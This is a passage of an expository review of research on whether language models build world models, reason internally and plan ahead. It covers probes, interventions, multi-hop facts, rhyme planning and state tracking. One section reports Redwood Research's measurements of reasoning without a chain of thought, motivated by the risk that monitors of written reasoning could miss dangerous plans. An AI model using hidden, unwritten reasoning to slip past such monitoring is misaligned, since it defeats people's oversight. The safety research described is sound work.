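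Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a loss that keeps the predicted internal states close to the real ones. On shortest taxi routes, their best version raised the compression score from 0.11 to 0.14 and, when 1% of turns were overridden, raised the share of valid rides from 69% to 73%. These gains are small compared with the difference between shortest routes and random walks. The added loss could not provide information about streets that the routes left out.

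Next-latent prediction, which Teoh and colleagues tried on taxi rides, trains a network to predict its own internal state. A small second network receives the final-layer activations at one token, along with the next token, and predicts the final-layer activations at that next token. Training reduces both the usual prediction loss and the second network's error. The second network is needed only during training.

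Teoh and colleagues proved that if both predictions are perfect, the activations at each token form a belief state. The activations give the odds of the next token. Given that token, the second network predicts the next activations, which give the odds of the following token, and so on. In the 0, 1, random example, the network would therefore have to represent 1 0 and 0 1 differently, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

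The table compares the three methods. In Countdown, a network has to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target number. For example, it can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by dividing 90 × 8 by 50 − 20.

| | Next token only | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, compression | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Taxi rides, valid with 75% of turns overridden | 85% | 95% | 95% |
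| Countdown, problems solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Language tests, average accuracy | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| Perplexity on web text | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

Both methods that look ahead, next-latent prediction and multi-token prediction, greatly improve results on Countdown. Next-latent prediction has a clearer advantage when it looks only one step further, solving 54.8% of the problems compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction. On ordinary language, the 1.3-billion-weight models hardly differed. Both methods also made next-token prediction slightly worse, so the network with the lowest prediction loss was not the best at the tasks that depend on tracking a state.

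### Prediction in an abstract space

Yann LeCun argues that errors accumulate as a model writes, and that predicting tokens can't produce the structured representations that planning needs. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns an observation, such as a video frame, into an abstract representation. Another predicts the representation of a later observation, given the action taken in between. The prediction can leave out irrelevant or random details, so a robot could predict where a cup will end up without predicting every reflection on the table.

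Removing the token target makes possible a failure called collapse. If the first network turned every observation into the same numbers, the second could predict them without error and neither would have learned anything. As *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) explains, predicting representations doesn't by itself determine what they should contain, so designers add constraints. As with the orbits, these human choices partly determine what the model learns. Some designers use a slowly changing copy of the first network to produce the targets, some add signals such as a robot's own joint positions, and some use a fixed network trained elsewhere.

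The evidence for predicting representations instead of raw inputs, as a JEPA does, is promising but early. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a mathematical link between a JEPA's training error and how far its plans fall short of the best ones. The size of the representation involves a trade-off, since a small one loses information and a large one needs more data. In the paper's experiments, predicting representations performed better than predicting raw inputs when observations were unpredictable and the planning tasks were hard.

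The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) argues that a language model can also be a world model. It defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for moving between states. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. But the tic-tac-toe program that looks up every game in a table would also fit, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a network represents anything beyond the text.

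Dubois's stronger point is that the alternatives form a spectrum, from next-token prediction through multi-token prediction, prediction of a summary of the coming text, and next-latent prediction to JEPA. Each step removes one restriction of ordinary language models. Detkov and Thomson's experiment fits this view, since their language models began to infer unseen relations when only the wording of the sentences changed.

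All the methods before JEPA on the spectrum can learn from ordinary text, and the internet has about ten trillion tokens of it. JEPA as LeCun describes it needs records of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next, and Dubois estimates the supply of those at about a billion. By that estimate, the main obstacle for JEPA is collecting such records, while at the other end of the spectrum it is computing power.

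## What do language models trained on text represent, and can they reason with it?

The networks in the game, taxi and orbit experiments each learned from artificial sequences about one small world. Language models learn from text about almost everything, and most of that text doesn't state exactly where things are. Researchers have still found representations of place and time in these models, but it has been harder to show that the models can reason with these representations.

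### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models represent where places are and when events happened. They used the base models, so instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can't explain what they found. They ran names such as "Fenway Park" and "Caspian Sea" through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of the name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. Other probes predicted the year a person died, the release date of a song, film or book, and the publication date of a New York Times headline.

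The table shows R² on names that the probes had not seen, using activations from 60% of the way through the layers.

| Names | Number | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
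| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Larger models had better maps. The probes did worst on New York, where many of the names are obscure schools and bridges, but the largest model also had its biggest relative lead there. Probes with an extra layer were hardly better than linear ones. Asking the model for the location before giving the name also made almost no difference, which suggests that the model retrieves a place's location whether or not it is asked to.

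### The objection from word statistics

Even when a probe predicts locations accurately, the geographic information may come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose a model represents only which country a place is in. The probe could learn the latitude and longitude of each country's centre as its weights, and would then put every French town at the centre of France. The predictions would look like a map, but the coordinates would come from the probe's training data.

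To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, the average error was 0.07 when the probe was trained on other places in the same country and 0.16 when it was not. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because the model could still be using groups of places that don't follow national borders.

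A second objection is that the map only reflects which words appear together in text. Texts mention Lyon with Paris more often than with Osaka, so a method that places words according to the words around them will produce something like a map. Earlier researchers had recovered rough coordinates from counts of which city names occur together, although they studied only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. The objection is probably right about the map's origin, since a network trained only on text can learn only from word patterns. Whether the network uses the map is a separate question.

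Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that language models use their representations of place and time. They found individual neurons whose activation tracked location or date across different kinds of names. In the 7-billion-weight model, they fixed one of the date neurons at various values while the model completed sentences like "[title] by [author] was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for the song, the film and the book they tried. When they switched off a location neuron, the loss rose most on tokens such as the code for a town's climate type, or "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". These were the most affected passages in a large sample, so they show what the neuron can influence, not how much the model normally depends on it.

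Choosing the right decade is also much simpler than reasoning with a map, for example to work out which of two cities a plane would reach first. A map of fixed locations contains no rule for how things change. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their findings as basic ingredients of a world model.

### Maps that models build but can't use

A prompt can describe a world that never appeared in training, which lets researchers compare how a model represents that world with how well it can use the representation. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on hidden grids and lines of 16 or 25 positions. The model read either a long random walk over a grid or a long list of neighbouring pairs from a line. In four open models with 4 billion to 27 billion weights, the activations for the words gradually came to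 reflect the layout, so that words close together on the grid had similar activations.

The researchers then asked the models for the next word of the walk in two ways. The models reliably continued with a neighbouring word when the walk was in their own reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer and the layout in the activations was at least as accurate as before.

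A harder test required the models to apply the layout. After the walk, the prompt gave about ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and then a word for the model to pair. The open models did poorly, scoring at most about 40% on the four-by-four grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, so they could learn the rule when they had the layout. The models' activations also reflected the grid less accurately for words in the examples than for words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that a probe can read them but the model can't use them for the task.

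A plausible explanation is that the activations for each word absorb a little of the words next to it in the walk, so neighbours become similar and a grid appears. This similarity would help the model predict the next word, but would give it no way to look up "two squares below". The same reasoning applies to the map of the world, since similar activations for Lyon and Paris could arise in much the same way during training.

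Models that write a chain of thought did better, but not reliably. The researchers tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some applied the rules fairly well on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

Other experiments with models of that generation point to similar gaps between having information about a layout and using it:

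- In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of small mazes with a chain of thought when the prompt listed which squares were connected, but only 16% to 34% when it showed the maze as a visual grid. A model that turned both formats into the same internal map should do about equally well on them. *SpatialBench*, the project's website, adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely without a chain of thought and reached 78% with one.
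- *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested models on text about an observer who turns around. The activations contained the observer's viewpoint, but the models had trouble connecting it with what the observer would see from there. Further training of only the attention components responsible improved the results.

Models can also make good judgments but explain them badly. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, gave models the drawing code for pulley systems and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system multiplies the force of a pull. Exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but the estimates rose and fell with the true values. They depended on the number of ropes and pulleys and not on irrelevant details such as rope thickness. In a second study, the models compared a working system with one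 whose parts were not connected. They picked the working system as the stronger one 84% of the time, but in their explanations they treated both systems as working and counted the supporting ropes.

Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models have an internal model of the pulleys that is separate from the reasoning they write down. But the models may have favoured the drawing that looked more like the pulley diagrams in their training data. Robertson and Wolff did not examine or change any activations, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

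### The capital of the state containing Dallas

If a model can reason internally, it should be able to reach an answer through an intermediate result that it never writes. For example, it could complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A correct answer alone doesn't show that the model takes both steps, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts and the model might have learned a direct link.

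In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced parts of the network with features that people can interpret, and traced how those features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these activated features that favour the answer "Austin". The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using the two steps and a direct association at the same time.

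The researchers then intervened on the intermediate step. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features that they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still named Dallas. The second step must therefore work on whatever state the activations represent. (The same study found that the model chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it, which bears on planning.)

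This is some of the clearest evidence of multi-step reasoning in a single pass, but the facts involved appear in thousands of texts. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

In a 2025 study of two-step reasoning, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on separate invented facts so that the models could not rely on links they had already learned. They then asked questions that required combining two facts without a chain of thought. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was a real fact from their original training. For example, a model might learn that a fictional person studied at a real university and then answer when that person's university was founded.

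*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models reliably answer two-step questions when the second step is within the training distribution but fail when it is outside, even though they have learned both facts.

The order of the layers may explain this. When the word "Texas" appears in a prompt, the early and middle layers retrieve facts about Texas. When the model has to work out "Texas" from "Dallas", it gets the result only after some of those layers have run, so it can then retrieve the capital of Texas only if later layers also store it. A fact that appeared in many kinds of sentence during training may be stored in both places, while a fact from a few fine-tuning examples may be stored only in the early layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looped layers, which the network runs through again so that the second step can use the same stored facts as the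 first.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), however, questions whether models resolve the steps of a multi-step question in order, from earlier layers to later ones. It also studies cases in which a model answers every single-step question correctly but gets the combined question wrong.

Models can also fail to use a fact in a direction that training didn't cover. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2024. In their best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed when asked to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Across many pairs of celebrities and parents, it correctly named the parent 79% of the time and the celebrity 33% of the time. Models can usually reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so they can reason about the relation. The problem is how training stores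 the fact. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is" adjusts the weights to produce her name after his, but that sentence doesn't train the model to produce his name after hers.

Detkov and Thomson studied the same failure in their invented worlds, where networks learned where "left" leads but not that "right" undoes it. Among networks that had seen the intermediate states in training, 64% of the errors gave the result of a different action from the same state, like naming Ines's parent when asked for her child. Networks trained without the intermediate states did learn to reverse actions, but they needed about 13 times as many training steps to get half of the unseen facts right as they needed to learn all the seen ones. A model could likewise learn which enzyme a drug blocks without being able to list the drugs that block that enzyme.

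### Why depth limits the number of steps

Within one layer, a transformer does many calculations in parallel, and none of them can use another's result, so a step that depends on an earlier step has to happen in a later layer. If each step took ten layers, a network with 80 layers could do at most eight steps in a row before it had to output a token. If the model writes each intermediate result as a token, it gets another pass through all 80 layers for the next step.

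A larger model can carry out more steps in sequence because it has more layers, but the number of layers grows much more slowly than the number of weights. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many weights as the smallest but only two and a half times as many layers, 80 compared with 32.

In some problems, a network can get around this limit by combining steps before it knows the starting point. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines how models follow objects through a series of shuffles. For example, three cups might start in the order ABC and go through four swaps of positions: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. Following the swaps one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally ABC.

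A network can also combine the first two swaps into a single shuffle that moves the first cup to third place, the second to first and the third to second. In the same layer, it can combine the last two swaps into a shuffle that moves the first cup to second place, the second to third and the third to first. The next layer combines these two shuffles, which together return every cup to where it started. Each added layer doubles the number of shuffles the network can combine, so four swaps take two layers and eight take three. A sequence of 100 shuffles takes seven layers, which are enough for up to 128, while applying one shuffle per layer would take about 100.

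Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models, mostly the 12-layer Pythia-160M, to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Probes and interventions both indicated that the models combined shuffles in groups, and the researchers found no evidence that they followed the shuffles one by one. The share of correct orders that a probe could read roughly doubled from layer to layer, whereas the one-by-one method would have added the same amount at each layer.

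Some of the models first used a shortcut, checking whether the number of swaps was even or odd. Each order of three cups can be reached only by an even number of swaps or only by an odd number, so this check rules out half of the six orders. After four swaps, for example, only ABC, BCA and CAB are possible. A network can do this in a few early layers and then use grouping to choose among the remaining orders. These models generally failed on shorter sequences than the models that used grouping alone. The order of the training examples could be enough to change which method a model learned, while model size made little difference. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text tended to learn grouping alone, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the shortcut.

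The experiment shows that a language model can learn to track a changing state efficiently. But the training program gave the correct order after every shuffle, whereas Othello transcripts never show the board. Li and colleagues also leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

Training on more natural changes can work too. *From Word to World* (2026) trained language models to predict the next state of five text environments, such as a simulated online shop. With enough training, the models captured how the environments worked, and improved predictably with more data and more weights. Their usefulness to an agent depended on the environment's complexity and how much of the possible behaviour the training covered, much as learning Manhattan's map depended on training routes that used every street.

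Grouping helps with shuffles because two shuffles always combine into another shuffle, whatever the starting order. "The state containing" and "the capital of" don't combine this way. To answer in one step, a network would need to have stored the state capital for each city separately. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is one such stored fact.

### How much models can do without writing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures what models can work out without a chain of thought. If models can reason extensively without one, people who monitor their written reasoning could miss dangerous plans. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* introduces a paper, *Think Fast* (2026), that covers 43 benchmarks. The paper's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half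 the time. The human times can be rough, as in Redwood Research's earlier *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, for which a Claude model estimated how long contestants would take over each problem.

*Think Fast* estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at three minutes, with an uncertainty range from under one minute to about an hour. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated most of the tests on that newer OpenAI model. The model was told to give its final answer immediately and used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table shows some of the results.

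| Task, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

In the first task, each lookup depends on the result of the one before, and GPT-6 Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, far more than the two steps of the Dallas question. The model didn't necessarily take ten steps in sequence. If all the entries are in the prompt, a network could link each entry to the next, then join the links into chains of two, four and eight, and cover ten lookups in four rounds. Sudoku and KenKen often require a solver to try a number, follow the consequences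 and go back, which is hard to do in parallel, and GPT-6 Astra got most of these puzzles wrong.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is difficult to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty range. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

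One commenter objected that the assumption contradicts the model's own curve and needs separate evidence. The researchers replied that GPT-6 Astra already does badly on some puzzles that take people a few minutes, so it would surely fail at much longer ones. The choice of how many imaginary benchmarks to add greatly affects the result, since adding only one gives a horizon of about an hour. The horizon for 80% success varies less, from one minute without the imaginary benchmarks to 1.5 minutes with them. Without writing out its reasoning, the model can therefore reliably do tasks that take a person about a minute, and sometimes much longer ones.

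Even so, progress has been faster than expected. *Think Fast* had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Extra tokens can help a model even when they contain no reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions to calculate at in parallel. They don't add layers, so they can't increase the number of steps the network can do in sequence.

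These measurements don't show how the ability changes with size alone, because successive models can differ in training data and reinforcement learning too. Balesni and his co-authors also found it unclear how two-step reasoning over invented facts changes as models grow. Both OpenAI models had been through reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from their scores what a base model of the same size could do in a single pass.

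## Do language models plan ahead?

A language model writes one token at a time, but it could plan inside the network, without a written plan, by choosing a token partly to suit another that comes much later. A model could also contribute to planning by predicting the result of each action, while a chain of thought, a search program or another model chooses among the actions. Next-token prediction might produce either ability without the other, and researchers have tested them with different experiments.

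### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the 2025 study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, Anthropic's researchers also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

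When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The edit changed the middle of the line as well as its end. The "rabbit" features had promoted other features that lead to comparisons, which explains the original words "like a starving", and the new line contains no comparison.

The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model originally ended the next line with "the peaceful night", but with the "green" features inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, such edits worked only at the line-break token.

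The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training after next-token prediction. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment on it or look for the same behaviour in its base model.

### Rhymes in open models

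Two groups that followed up the experiment divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and this representation causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning.

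Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, including base models. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at a single token of a new poem. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After an edit towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

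To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply that word again. If the rest of the second line had led up to the rhyme, the model should often find a word with the right sound even without the first line. Every model did so more often than chance. After an edit, the models found the new rhyme about as often as they had found the original without an edit.

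The method also worked on questions. When the researchers edited the activations at the question mark towards an answer that begins with a consonant, the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer. The effects were generally stronger in larger and instruction-tuned models, but base models showed them too. Prediction training can therefore produce some planning without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

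Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They asked the models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" should follow it. Only the largest model reliably chose "an". The two smallest always chose "a", which is more common in English. Some models computed an answer but did not make the earlier words agree with it, and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Amplifying the features for the planned word helped the 4-billion and 8-billion models choose "an", so they had part of the planning mechanism.

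In rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models usually began the second line without preparing its ending. Near the end of that line, attention retrieved the sound to rhyme with from the first line. Editing that sound made the larger models produce the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But Hanna and Ameisen found that the model was equally likely to complete the original line and the line written under the edit with the new rhyme, so the edit had not produced words that led to it any better.

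Hanna and Ameisen's result may differ from Maar and colleagues' partly because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the edit, so that only the words of the second line could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the edit in place while the model chose the last word, and its push towards the new rhyme may have hidden a weak effect of the wording. They found that some features of the larger models set up short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night".

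### Where the information is and whether the model uses it

A model could also carry information about the rhyme without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict the second line's last word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, probes at the line break outperformed probes at the next token by a wider margin in larger models. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency, so rhyming seems to require information that models don't usually have so early.

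Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line used the other poem's rhyme in 63% of cases at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although probes could detect the rhyme there. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in all three models. Qwen and Llama were attending to that word while they wrote the second line.

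The 70-billion-weight Llama model had no plan at the line break, but the smaller Gemma model did, so size alone doesn't guarantee one. Five of Gemma's attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of the effect by carrying the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

### Preparation or accident

Rhyme is a special case because the first line determines how the last word must sound. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked whether models prepare for later tokens in general. A transformer's activations at one token can help with later predictions because attention can read them at later positions. This can happen in two ways. In pre-caching, the network computes something at the current token that is useful only later. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, it computes what it needs to predict the next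 token, and the result happens to help with later predictions too.

To separate the two, the researchers introduced myopic training, which a later study applied to Othello. A myopic network can still use activations from earlier tokens, but its training does not reward it for preparing them for later use.

The first experiment uses a task in which it helps to prepare for later outputs. The network reads a series of random numbers, each with a switch. Usually the network should output just the latest number, but when the switch is on, it should output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers. An efficient network computes each sine when it reads the number and adds them up later, instead of waiting and computing all ten at once.

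When the switch was on 30% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that each sine had a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰ = 0.90).

On real text, preparation mattered much less. A small network with the design of GPT-2 reached a prediction loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version without access to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Context therefore reduced the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without being trained to prepare for later tokens. Preparation also worsened the ordinary network's next-token predictions only slightly. A second network that read the ordinary network's earlier activations, and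 only had to predict its own next token, had a loss just 0.02 lower.

In further tests on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between the two kinds of training grew with model size. The researchers started these runs from models that had already completed ordinary training, so they measure what each model loses when it can no longer learn to prepare for later tokens.

A later study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap. Its tiny models, trained on children's stories, had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The larger gap may be partly because its myopic training was stricter. Wu and colleagues let the loss at a later token adjust the weights that attention uses to read earlier activations, while the later study blocked this too. Myopic models represented grammar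 about as well as ordinary ones, so their higher loss came from something other than grammar.

The same study examined the language model Gemma 2 2B. It measured how much each feature affected the next token and how much it affected later ones, then checked which features a linear map used to predict tokens several places ahead. The map relied more on features that mainly affected the next token than on features that mainly affected later ones. A linear map can therefore predict future tokens from a model's activations even if the model does not plan, because nearby tokens often depend on the same information.

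Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training on next-token prediction does little to encourage planning. A network that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives "an" from the training text, which makes "accountant" easy to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes "a" instead has to continue from it, so the mistake affects the rest of its output. Reinforcement learning may therefore reward planning more strongly.

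### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

The clearest look-ahead found inside neural networks is in programs trained to win games. Ma and Rui cite the chess network Leela Chess Zero, in which Jenner and colleagues found representations of future moves, as an example of what next-step prediction can produce. But the network learns from games played with a search program. It is trained to predict the winner and to match the moves the search favored after exploring many continuations, so its training examples, unlike most text, are products of look-ahead.

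Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a wrong push can make it unsolvable. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported that a network trained on Sokoban by reinforcement learning represented the routes along which it would push the boxes, and that editing these representations changed its moves. The network had no built-in search procedure, so this is good evidence that a neural network can learn to plan internally. But the network was rewarded for solving puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether next-token prediction also produces planning.

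### Exact rules for an ordinary planner

A network can support planning without looking ahead itself if researchers can extract what it has learned about actions and give that to a planning program. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, did this with puzzles written in STRIPS, a notation planning researchers have used for decades. In STRIPS, a state is a list of true facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them.

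For example, a robot hand can stack block A on block B if it is holding A and nothing is on top of B. Afterwards, A is on B, nothing is on top of A, and the hand is empty. Given the rules for every action, a starting state and a goal, a planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

The researchers trained transformers on sequences of actions from five domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, sliding numbered tiles, crossing a maze, and delivering packages by truck and plane. The sequences did not include the intermediate states.

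1. Each training sequence began with special tokens that listed the facts true at the start. It ended with "test" tokens, one for each fact, which counted as legal actions only if that fact was true at the end.
2. The network learned to predict whether each action, including each test, was legal.
3. After training, the researchers stopped a sequence at any point, added a test token and read off whether the network judged it legal. This told them which facts the network took to be true at that point.
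4. They compared the facts before and after every action. A fact became a precondition if it was true before at least 95% of the action's occurrences, and the most common change became the effect.
5. They gave the resulting rules to an ordinary planning program, with new starting states and goals.

The table compares a transformer with a special attention rule against two standard designs that mark token positions in different ways. The ranges cover the five domains.

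| | Special attention rule | Standard, sinusoidal positions | Standard, rotary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long new sequences judged entirely correctly | 96–100% | 24–51% | 36–58% |
| Problems solved with rules extracted from short sequences | 98–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Problems solved with rules extracted from long sequences | 93–100% | 0–1% | 0–32% |

Whether a fact is true depends only on the last action that changed it, so the special rule, called stick-breaking attention, favours recent tokens. Each token, starting with the most recent, takes a share of the remaining attention equal to its relevance score. If the three latest actions have scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, from newest to oldest, they receive 0.1, 0.72 (0.8 of the remaining 0.9) and 0.16 (0.9 of the remaining 0.18). The oldest of the three has the highest score but gets little attention, because a more recent relevant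 action has probably replaced its effect.

The special rule was essential only on long sequences. Rules derived from the standard transformers using short sequences also solved nearly every planning problem, although the transformers themselves failed to judge long sequences. A planner that has the rules can apply them for any number of steps without losing track of the state. The Manhattan taxi network similarly had a better map than its long routes suggested.

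The other condition makes the result harder to transfer to language models. During training, about half of the candidate actions were illegal and labeled as such, and the network could not attend to them later in the sequence. Text sometimes states that an action is impossible, but it doesn't come with a label for every step. The researchers also had to know the full list of facts in advance to make the test tokens.

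In principle, the rules of a planning domain can be learned from legal action sequences alone. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) describes an algorithm, not a neural network, that does this. It assumes that every effect of an action changes something. One hypothesis might be that only picking up and dropping an object change some hidden fact about it. The two actions would then have to alternate, because neither can have the same effect twice in a row. A sequence with two pick-ups and a drop between them fits this hypothesis, but it rules out the hypothesis that only picking up changes the fact, because the second pick-up would have nothing to change. The algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit every sequence and builds the rules from them.

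Legal sequences can contain enough information to recover the rules of a domain. Núñez-Molina and colleagues show that a transformer can learn such rules exactly when its training data make them plain. The network doesn't choose actions or compare them with a goal. This fits the weak form of the claim about next-token prediction, which allows outside tools to do the rest of the planning.

### Language models as simulators

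Most domains have no complete list of facts, so an agent may need a model that predicts in ordinary language what an action will result in. *From Word to World* compared several prompted models with small base models fine-tuned on records of agents' actions and the responses to them. The first three rows of the table show how often a model's predicted response matched the real one exactly.

| | Household | Science laboratory | Text adventure | Online shop |
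|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 71% | 79% |
| Success of simulated plans, relative to acting in the real environment | 96% | 91% | 92% | 67% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025, predicted most of the simulated household's responses without examples, and three examples improved its accuracy considerably. Fine-tuning made a much smaller model nearly perfect at the same task. The text adventure's scores understate the models' accuracy, because the game can describe the same state in several ways. In the shop, three examples didn't help Claude, and even the fine-tuned model got about a fifth of the responses wrong. The shop's search results depend on a large catalogue, which a model can't deduce from rules.

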